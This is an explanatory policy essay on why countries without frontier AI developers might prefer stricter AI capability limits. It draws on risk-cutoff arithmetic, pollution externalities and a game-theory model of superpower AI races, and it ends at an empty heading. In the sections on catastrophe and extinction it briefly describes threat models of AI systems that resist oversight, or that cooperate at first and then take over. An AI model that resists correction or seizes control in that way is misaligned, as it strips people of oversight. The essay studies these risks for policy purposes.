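# Asymmetric exposure to AI risks and benefits as a reason for stricter limits

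## Frontier developers, capability limits and external costs

Asymmetric exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) means that a few countries build the most capable AI systems, but a disaster caused by such a system could harm many others. Nearly all of the leading systems come from companies in the United States and China, while a large enough disaster would affect every country. One argument in AI policy concludes that the other countries have good reason to want stricter limits on AI capabilities, because they share the danger but receive less of the profit. The argument borrows terms from AI regulation and the economics of pollution.

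### Frontier developers and host states

A frontier developer is a company or public project that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training is the long computation in which a system, or "model", learns from data, and it determines most of what the model can do. Because the highest capability keeps rising, a developer that stops improving its models soon falls behind the frontier.

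As of late 2026, the leading AI developers are American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. Dozens of Chinese companies train competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and Gul sees no small group of leaders among them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A model can count as notable because it is highly cited or historically interesting, so these figures are a better guide to activity than to rank.

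How far China trails depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one capabilities index, found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. Three months later Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a widely watched ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found K3 well below the newest frontier models in hacking ability. On this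 evidence the best Chinese developers are near the frontier but not at it. They are close enough to meet the definition, and a lag of some months is short compared with the years that governments usually need to agree on a treaty.

A host state is a state with jurisdiction over one or more frontier developers. For most purposes, this means the United States or China. Jurisdiction matters because it lets a government give a developer orders. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). All other states are states without frontier developers. They can regulate how people and companies use AI on their own territory, but developers decide what to build, and how capable to make it, under another government's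 law.

### Capability limits

A capability limit is a level of AI capability beyond which a rule bars development or release, or allows it only under certain conditions. The rule can define that level by a model's test results or by a proxy that is easier to measure and tends to rise with capability. The usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run.

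*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes one law based on tested ability and another based on compute. The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess using technical tools, including benchmarks (standardised tests). Under the Act, a model is also presumed to have these capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model on which others can build) trained using more than 10^26 operations.

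These limits are mild, since a company may exceed either one if it accepts the duties that follow. A stricter rule of the first kind might forbid the release of any model that, in tests, gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines how the conditions could tighten in stages. At first, a company would only have to notify its government before a very large training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need a regulator's approval before training began. The conditions for release could tighten similarly, from sharing safety results with the government to waiting for a regulator's permission.

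A stricter limit is one set at a lower level. A limit of 10^25 training operations is stricter than one of 10^26 because it covers models trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, which puts it above the first limit but below the second. Strictness in this sense doesn't depend on how severe the consequences of exceeding the limit are. A total ban at 10^27 would be less strict than a reporting duty at 10^25, though far more burdensome for any company that reached it.

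Belfield argues for using compute, even if capability is the real concern, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. Runs of this size also need enormous numbers of specialised chips, so they are hard to hide and governments have only a few companies to watch.

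Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, however. Epoch AI's index gave nearly the same score to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and xAI's Grok 3, released a few weeks later, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training compute. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time, by about tenfold every two years according to estimates cited in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). If that rate holds, a performance level that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in two years, and a fixed compute limit will allow steadily more capable models. Belfield expected governments to raise their thresholds over time so that the rules covered only a handful of the largest systems, but a state concerned about the absolute level of danger would want to lower them.

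### Catastrophe and external costs

The harms at issue are catastrophes, meaning harms on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death across borders. AI could cause them in several ways. One is loss of control, which Schwab and colleagues define to cover systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, that resist oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. Another is mass-casualty misuse, in which a state or private group uses AI to make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons when it could not have done so otherwise. A third is conflict among states, either through a war that AI provokes or makes deadlier, or through one power using a lead in AI to dominate the rest by force.

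The argument draws on the economic idea of an external cost, or externality, which is a cost that falls on people who neither decide on the activity causing it nor are paid for bearing it. For example, suppose a dye factory is upstream of a fishing village. An extra day of production earns the owner $1,000 but kills fish that would have brought the villagers $1,500. The owner runs the factory anyway because the villagers bear the loss, and together they and the owner are $500 worse off. If the owner had to pay for the fish, the factory would stay shut that day.

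Suppose now that the day's production earns $2,000 and the loss of fish is still $1,500. The two groups together gain, but the villagers will vote to close the factory unless someone compensates them. An external cost therefore distorts the judgement of both sides. The owner, who ignores the fish, wants too much production, and villagers who get nothing from the dye may want too little. The village's preference for a strict rule therefore doesn't settle how strict the rule should be.

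Ho and colleagues, a group of academics and researchers at companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, applied the idea to states. They wrote that the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI could create "global externalities", and that development in one jurisdiction would inevitably affect the others. In this analogy, the frontier developer and its host state are the factory, and the other states are downstream. National rules offer a downstream state limited protection because AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. The host state also has a motive to regulate too little. Ho and colleagues pointed to the geopolitical advantages of rapid AI development, and to the arguments about national competitiveness that opponents of regulation were already making in 2023.

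The comparison is inexact. The river carries the waste away from the factory, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people in the host state as readily as anywhere else. The villagers may also benefit from the factory by wearing cloth coloured with its dye, just as people everywhere use American and Chinese AI models. And polluted water does damage every day, while an AI catastrophe may never happen, so the dispute is about how large a chance of disaster is worth running, and for whom.

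### Kinds of state without frontier developers

States without frontier developers otherwise have little in common. Several supply the AI industry with chips or chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Ho and colleagues list Dutch export controls alongside American and Japanese ones among the measures that keep certain chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. In Taiwan, a single company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, although TSMC also began production at an expanded American operation in 2025. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need and also trains its own models. All three states earn money from the race to build more capable systems, and unlike most other states, they have supplies they could withhold from it.

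The United Kingdom's position is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the world's strongest AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models under both countries. Schwab and colleagues, who classify developers by the location of their headquarters, count the United Kingdom among the states that host no frontier developer. British law applies to the people and offices in London, so the country has more control over frontier work than, say, Italy. But the parent company answers to the US government, and it could move the work elsewhere if it disliked British rules.

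France has its own developer, Mistral AI, but it trails the frontier. In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that the model moved France into third place among countries, behind the United States and China. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave the early version 38 points on its index. It was the best model from outside the United States and China, but it trailed open models from four Chinese companies. Further training improved the model, and according to Nolan, Mistral then reported 41% on a test of coding agents, level with the Chinese model GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 had scored 60.9%.

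Schwab and colleagues also place France outside the frontier, based on training compute. At the end of July 2026, before Large 4 came out, they judged from published estimates that Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere had both stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. But that threshold is a poor way to tell France from China, because Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which it marks as speculative, put Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at only 1.5 × 10^25 operations and even OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25. The test results are better evidence that France is outside the frontier. France's interests are mixed either way, because a limit just above Mistral's level would hold back the company's American rivals and leave Mistral free to catch up, while a much lower one would stop Mistral too.

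A low-income importer such as Malawi is at the far end. It has no frontier laboratory and no part of the chip supply chain that others depend on, and it buys AI services from abroad or uses free ones. Ho and colleagues warned that many of the societies with most to gain from AI may lack the internet access, computing power and trained people to use it. Such a country has very little to offer or threaten in a negotiation over limits.

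Much of the writing on these questions uses the term "middle powers", which has no settled definition. Broadly, a middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that is not a superpower. Schwab and colleagues note that scholars of international relations have defined the term by military and material strength, regional influence, behaviour in international bodies and the way a state describes itself. Writers on AI policy usually use it more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues include any state without a frontier developer, regardless of wealth, that has enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy their models. Kenya, Nigeria and Peru therefore count alongside Germany and Japan. Malawi would probably not qualify under any of these definitions, so evidence about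 what middle powers want, including the AI rules that some have already adopted, comes mostly from states with more money and influence.

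## The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument that states without frontier developers should want stricter limits on AI has five premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI would harm these states about as much, per person, as it would harm host states.
2. They receive a much smaller share of the gain from more capable AI.
3. They weigh gains and losses roughly as host states do.
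4. A stricter capability limit would lower the risk at small cost to them.
5. States act on interests of this kind.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, these states should prefer a stricter limit than host states would choose for themselves. If premise 5 holds too, they will press for one.

### The risk cutoff

Some simple arithmetic shows how the disagreement arises. Suppose a developer is ready to build a system more capable than any before it. Let p be the probability that the system causes a catastrophe, b the gain per person if it doesn't, and h the loss per person if it does. The gain and the loss need a common unit, such as dollars or years of healthy life, and both count from the situation in which nobody builds the system. The expected gain is then (1 − p)b and the expected loss is ph, so going ahead pays when

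(1 − p)b > ph

Collecting the terms that contain p gives b > p(b + h). Going ahead therefore pays as long as p is below

b / (b + h)

This is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worth it for a given party.

Suppose h is 1,000 everywhere, and b is 100 in a host state and 20 in a state without a frontier developer. The host state's cutoff is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, and the other state's is 20/1,020, or 2.0%. If the system carries a 5% risk, a person in the host state has an expected gain of 95 and an expected loss of 50, for a net gain of 45. A person in the other state has the same expected loss but an expected gain of only 19, for a net loss of 31. A government that cares only about its own citizens would approve the system in the host state and oppose it in the other. Both governments would approve a system with a 1% risk and oppose one with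 a 10% risk.

These numbers are invented to show how the argument works. Since p and h are the same for both states, the cutoffs differ only because b does. People in the second state are as willing to take risks as people in the first, but they gain less from the same gamble.

Opposing one system is different from supporting a capability limit. A limit usually leaves less capable systems available, so the fair comparison is between a more capable system and a less capable one. The weaker system might, for example, carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe and provide 40% of the stronger system's benefits.

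| | Host state | State without a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| More capable system (5% risk): gain if no catastrophe | 100 | 20 |
| More capable system: expected result | +45 | −31 |
| Less capable system (0.5% risk): gain if no catastrophe | 40 | 8 |
| Less capable system: expected result | +35 | +3 |

A limit that allows only the weaker system reduces expected harm by 45 per person in both countries. It also reduces expected benefits by about 55 per person in the host state and about 11 per person in the other state. The host is therefore better off without the limit, and the other state is better off with it. The other state still wants AI, since it is slightly better off with the weaker system than with neither.

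Host states also have a limit to the risk they will accept. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model superpowers racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant kind of thinking. In this model, a moratorium can serve a superpower's own interest when the harm from an uncontrolled system exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. The argument from asymmetric exposure is compatible with that result because it requires only that host states tolerate more risk than other states do. If the risk is high enough, everyone should want to stop.

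### Who has made the argument

Parts of the argument date from 2016, when Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn first drafted their chapter *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They pointed out that superintelligence would expose everyone to risk, whether or not they took part in the project or agreed to it. Their example was a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but "would receive her share of the risk". They concluded that fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits. More generally, they urged policymakers to consider compensating people for the risks that others' activities impose on them, especially where the victims could not be compensated afterwards because they would be dead.

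A capability limit lowers p, while compensation raises b. In the example above, increasing the second state's gain from 20 to about 53 would raise its cutoff to 5%, removing its reason to oppose the more capable system. Bostrom and his co-authors were writing about what fairness requires, whereas the argument here is about what states should want for themselves.

In 2023 Ho and colleagues treated the dangers of advanced AI as externalities between states and warned that the economic benefits of commercial AI could go mainly to developed countries. These claims cover both halves of the asymmetry, but Ho and colleagues didn't conclude that the countries left out should want stricter limits. They instead proposed institutions, including an expert commission, a body to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. Countries could then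 receive access to AI as a reward for joining a system of rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't contain the argument, although some people trace it there. The institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, released the statement on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatures, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It lists dangers from economic obsolescence to extinction without distinguishing the countries that build AI from the rest. The signatories quoted in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) don't draw the distinction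 either. For example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for adequate safety measures, reasons that apply to Americans as much as to Kenyans.

At least one less prominent signatory did give the asymmetry as a reason for signing. This person wrote that all of humanity would share the risks while the benefits would be concentrated in the United States, China or both, and that some risk might be acceptable if everyone stood to benefit. In reply to a comment, the signatory explained that the post assumed developers would keep control of their systems. The signatory was worried that one or two countries would hold a permanent monopoly on superintelligence. This version departs from premise 1, because such a monopoly would harm only the countries outside it.

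By 2026 the asymmetry was a common theme in writing about middle powers, though writers usually drew a different conclusion from it. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, warned that a country without its own frontier AI "may capture the risks while failing to reap the benefits". The risks Leicht had in mind include criminals equipped with AI, cheaper competition for exporters, and a steady loss of power to countries with better systems. Few of them are catastrophes in the sense used here. Leicht advises middle powers to obtain frontier AI, use it well, and make themselves valuable enough to keep it.

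In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026) attribute a similar fear to governments, which worry about missing the benefits of advanced AI while "still bearing the brunt of its harms". This worry had grown in June 2026, when a US order suspended access to Anthropic's models less than two weeks after the company announced it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding points in the AI supply chain that give a country leverage, which they consider valuable in almost every future they examine. The leverage is chiefly a way to protect access to the best models, which is a different aim from stopping anyone from building them.

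*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* comes closer to the full argument. It describes three possible ends to a race between superpowers: one superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning overwhelming power over everyone else; humans lose control of AI and go extinct or are permanently disempowered; or a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader and starts a major war. Middle powers have little chance of winning the race and can't stop it alone. They can ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI and respects their sovereignty, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". If that is their best option, they have a strong interest in preventing the race altogether.

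### What would break the premises

The cutoff depends on the ratio of b to h, so a smaller loss can offset a smaller gain. If the second state's loss in the example were 200 instead of 1,000, its cutoff would be 20/220, or 9.1%, the same as the host's. The two states would then accept the same level of risk, even though their benefits would still differ.

That could happen if the catastrophe spared most people outside the host states, which would contradict premise 1. A war between the United States and China might do so, depending on where they fought and with what weapons, but extinction would not. The remaining case, in which one superpower comes to dominate the world, also contradicts premise 1 but strengthens the conclusion, because the winner loses less than everyone else. If the host's loss in the example fell to 500 while the other state's stayed at 1,000, the host's cutoff would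 rise to 16.7% and the gap would widen.

Premise 2 would fail if most of the gain from AI reached its users, wherever they lived. The profits of American companies don't settle this, because b includes everything a system does for a person, from cheaper software to a cure for a disease. A French patient diagnosed with the help of an American model may gain far more than the developer earns from the query. If the second state gained 80 instead of 20, its cutoff would be 7.4%, and it would approve the system with a 5% risk. To support the premise, a study would have to compare gains across whole populations.

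The loss could also be smaller relative to the gain because people value the two differently. An extra $1,000 a year matters more in Malawi than in Switzerland, and people with fewer years left to live have less to lose from an early death. Premise 3 would be false if these differences were large enough to offset the smaller gain. A model that combines economic growth with catastrophic risk can test whether they are. The premise may well be true for Germany but false for Malawi.

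Premise 4 makes two claims, that a stricter limit lowers the risk and that these states give up little by accepting it. The first claim depends on who obeys the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rests on the view that a halt must extend to all countries, since otherwise only the cautious ones would stop. A limit that only some countries obey could leave these states worse off than no limit. If the limit in the example still reduced the second state's gain from 20 to 8, but development elsewhere kept the risk at 4%, the state's expected result would be about −32, slightly worse than the −31 it faced without any limit.

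Stricter limits could also do more harm than the premise allows. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), from the University of Oxford, includes the condition that safety requirements should not unduly constrain the use of AI against poverty. A limit on the most capable systems might not affect most such uses, if ordinary models can already tutor children or advise farmers. It would do more harm if poor countries needed the most capable systems for something ordinary models couldn't do, such as developing a malaria vaccine. Bostrom and colleagues raised the more speculative possibility that superintelligence could greatly extend human life. If so, people who care about their own survival might want it soon enough to benefit, because they would die during a long delay. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also lose chip and equipment sales if a limit slowed the race,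 while Kenya would not.

### What states should want, what they will demand, and what is right for the world

People who cite the asymmetry often shift, without saying so, from a claim about what exposed states should want to a claim about what they will demand, and then to a claim about what limit the world should adopt. Each claim needs different evidence.

Premises 1 to 4 answer the question of what a state should want, which depends on its interests. A state can have an interest in a strict limit even if its government has never considered one, just as a town can have an interest in a flood barrier that no one there has asked for.

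Under premise 5, a state's demands depend on what its government believes and what it thinks it can obtain. The arithmetic above gave both states the same estimate of p, but real governments may disagree about it. Leicht observes that fear of AI disruption fades with distance, from "outright frenzy" inside the AI companies to mild discomfort overseas. In the example, a government with a cutoff of 2.0% will welcome the system if it believes the risk is 1%, while a host government with a cutoff of 9.1% will try to stop it if it believes the risk is 10%. The more exposed country would then be the less cautious one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute hopes this will change and expects other countries to sign its draft treaty "once they understand AI risks better".

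Governments may also have other priorities. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many of them, securing a fair share of AI's benefits is more pressing than addressing its risks. For example, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Countries that hold this view could be mistaken about their own interests, but the view could equally be evidence that premise 2, 3 or 4 is wrong for them.

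Even a government that wants a strict limit may have better uses for its influence. Suppose the second state in the example can bargain either for the limit or for better access to the more capable system, which would raise its gain from 20 to 40. Better access would improve its expected result by 19 per person, and the limit would improve it by 34 if the campaign for it succeeded. If the state could be sure of getting access, it should press for the limit only when the campaign's chance of success is above about 56%. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the chance is very low, because no US government will let other countries dictate what it does on AI. Leicht therefore argues that campaigners who ask middle powers to use scarce leverage on frontier regulation are often asking them to act against their narrow national interest. Someone who accepts this objection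 to pressing for a limit can still believe that the state would be better off if the limit existed.

Demands are also poor evidence of interests because a government might support strict rules to hold back a foreign competitor, or oppose them for fear of American retaliation. In either case, its position would be a poor guide to how it weighs the risk of catastrophe.

Each state's cutoff counts only its own people, so neither is necessarily the right limit for the world. The villagers downstream of the dye factory had good reason to vote for closure even when the dye was worth more than the fish. A cutoff for the whole world would have to include everyone's gains and losses, and in the two-state example it would lie somewhere between 2.0% and 9.1%, depending on how many people live in each state. If applied worldwide, the exposed state's cutoff would reject some systems whose expected benefits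 to humanity exceeded their expected harms, and the host's would accept some whose expected harms exceeded their expected benefits. Bostrom and his co-authors gave a related warning about their own compensation principle: making developers pay for the harms they impose on others, while ignoring the benefits they provide to others, could produce worse incentives than ignoring both.

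## Who would bear the harm of an AI catastrophe

Premise 1 is that an AI catastrophe would harm people in states without frontier developers about as much as people in host states. Whether this is true depends on the kind of catastrophe. Extinction would kill everyone, but an engineered pandemic would probably kill more people where health systems are weak. If one country used AI to dominate the world, most of the harm would fall on people in other countries.

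### Extinction and loss of control

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI and then die out or permanently lose their power over events. Some imagine a single system that cooperates at first and then suddenly takes over. Others imagine people handing over one task after another, in business, politics and social life, until they can't take control back.

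The host state is no safer in either case. Its control over developers may affect the probability of catastrophe, but an AI system that could defeat the American government could also defeat Malawi's, so the loss per person would be the same in both countries. In the gradual case, the harm could differ somewhat between countries, since one that adopts AI slowly would keep human officials and managers for longer. It would still have to deal with foreign economies and armies run by AI, so its caution would probably only delay the harm.

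### Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics

The harm from misuse depends heavily on a country's defences. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China-linked groups used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025, in the first publicly reported large-scale operation of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A month later the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warned that developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, since attackers can look for regions with weak defences.

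Survey results fit this warning. In a World Economic Forum survey, 84% of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa were confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Confidence is a poor measure of actual defences, but Engineering News' *Global threat of cyber-fraud necessitates sharing intelligence, aligning standards* reports from the same research that 65% of organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean and 63% in sub-Saharan Africa lacked the skills to meet their security goals.

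Defenders can also use a model like Mythos to find and repair flaws before an attack. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the risk to the financial system will depend partly on who has access to the most advanced tools and the computing power to run them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. The company was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, which leaves most countries without a partner of their own.

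Access also depends on the government of the developer's country. The June 2026 directive behind Anthropic's suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 barred only foreigners from the models. Two weeks later, the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The European Union won an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

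The interruption was short, and some of the protection reaches countries without access. When a partner repairs a widely used program, a bank in Lima can install the same repair as a bank in Chicago. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But the bank in Lima needs staff to install the repair, and software that only Peru's tax office uses will stay unrepaired unless someone checks it. Rich states also worry about access. Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fears of losing access to foreign models have accelerated Seoul's push to control the AI that defends its critical infrastructure.

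A cyberattack would count as a catastrophe here only if it shut off power, water or medical care for a long time. An engineered disease could cause mass death across borders more directly, and evidence from natural outbreaks suggests that it would hit poor countries harder. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) reports that COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries, while in the more recent mpox emergency, vaccines took almost two years to reach the low-income countries affected.

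The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) scores 54 African countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 41.5 out of 100, up from 32.4 in 2021. The average for biosecurity, which includes securing dangerous pathogens and screening the people who handle them, was only 14.9. Most countries with high scores before COVID-19 had lower death rates during it, although according to the GHS Index, political will and public trust also strongly affected the results.

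Much of this capacity also depends on foreign money. In 2022, external funders paid for nearly 80% of low-income countries' spending on preventing and responding to health threats, according to the World Economic Forum's *Funding gaps threaten global health security, warns OECD* (2025). Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* warns that this funding model is collapsing just as AI makes biological weapons easier to develop.

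A deliberate attack might follow a different pattern, since terrorists may be more likely to release a disease in New York than in Lilongwe, and a deadly enough disease could overwhelm every health system. Except in such cases, premise 1 understates the harm to poor countries, which strengthens the case for a stricter limit. In the earlier example, a state that gains 20 from a new system and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe has a risk cutoff of 2.0%. If weak defences raised its loss to 1,500, the cutoff would fall to 1.3%. Germany and Japan, whose health systems are comparable to America's, have much less reason to adjust their cutoffs.

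### Domination and war

Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first country with superintelligence would gain overwhelming power over all others. People who hold this view expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, so that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader would then use its better AI to develop new weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. With these it could force every other country to end its AI programme, which would make the lead permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the result as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

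Domination by the winner of an AI race is an externality, since it falls mainly on the states that didn't win, including one of the host states. Suppose a race carries a 15% chance of loss of control, and otherwise the United States wins 60% of the time and China 40%. An American then has a 34% chance of ending up under another country's domination, a Chinese citizen 51%, and a Kenyan 85%. The odds are invented, but Kenya can't win, so its position would be the worst under any odds that gave both superpowers some chance.

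Domination would harm some people more than others. The winner might treat its allies well, and some states could retain enough leverage to protect themselves, for instance by keeping their nuclear weapons, as the research group Forethought advises. Amadori and colleagues think the winning state might not remain stable, in which case its own citizens could also suffer. It is also uncertain whether anyone could achieve such dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. They also cite other analysts who think spies would soon erase any lead. If Fearon and these analysts are right, domination adds little to the case for stricter limits.

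A race could also end in war before anyone won it. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that uncertainty about AI could lead both sides to expect victory. The host states would be more exposed to such a war than most, because a nuclear war between the United States and China would kill people first in those two countries and in nearby allies such as Japan and South Korea. Brazil would suffer from the collapse of trade and perhaps from a colder climate, but its loss per person could well be smaller, in which case premise 1 would fail.

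### When racing states would want to stop

Host states share most of these dangers, and the game-theory model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows how large a danger would make them want to stop. It has two players, rival superpowers that each choose once between racing and pausing. The best choice depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the lead that the stronger state, the frontrunner, has over the weaker one, the laggard. It is zero for equal rivals.
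- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, when a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) falls on both states, whichever of them loses control. The unit is the value of a safe win, so a C of 3 means a loss three times as large as that gain.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's odds of winning.

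One analysis assumes that a state that pauses and still wins has a perfectly safe system, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. These forecasts are about AI in general, so they are weak evidence for the extra risk that racing adds.

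A state's expected result is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the probability that its own system would be safe and r is the probability that its rival's would be. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

In a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1), two equal rival states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. When C is 1, racing against a paused rival is worth 0.57 and pausing is worth 0.50, so each state would break a moratorium. When C is 2, racing against a paused rival is worth only 0.45, so a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too. A state that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing is then worth 0.13 and pausing is worth −0.06.

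The paper divides the possibilities into four "strategic worlds". The ranges of C in the table come from setting W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in the paper's formulas.

| World | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | Equal rivals, C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal rivals, C above 8.9 |
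| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Capability gap of 0.2, C between 1.4 and 3.6 |

Subversion is possible only when one rival is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, so it has less need to race. The laggard is likely to lose unless it races. A pause is easier to sustain when victory is less valuable (lower W) or uncertainty is greater (higher σ). For equal rivals, lowering W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 cuts the minimum C for a stable moratorium from 1.6 to about 0.8.

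The host state in the earlier example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000, has a C of 10. Two equal rivals with those stakes, each facing a 15% risk from racing, would both pause even without a treaty or any concern for the rest of the world.

The asymmetry therefore matters only in a middle range of risk. In the earlier example, the limit allowed only the weaker system. The state without a frontier developer prefers that limit once the stronger system's risk is above 1.7%, and the host prefers it above 5.9%, so they disagree only between those two figures. Someone who puts the risk at 15% and accepts these stakes can argue for a strict limit on the same grounds in Washington and Nairobi. If the risk is 3%, only the government in Nairobi should want the limit, because the two countries' exposure differs.

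The model excludes states without frontier developers because so few countries have the necessary computing power and talent, but its formulas can be used to work out how a race would affect them. If a state that can't win receives what a loser receives, it gets 1 − W when either superpower wins safely and loses C when control fails. It therefore prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race at any positive value of C. The superpowers do too, because a pause in this model removes all the risk without reducing anyone's benefits. Unlike other states, however, the superpowers are tempted to cheat. A real moratorium would probably also delay some medicines and economic growth, which the model omits.

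A pause by one superpower would do little to protect everyone else. If one of two equally matched superpowers pauses, the chance of losing control of AI falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the state still racing will probably win.

### Disagreement about the probability

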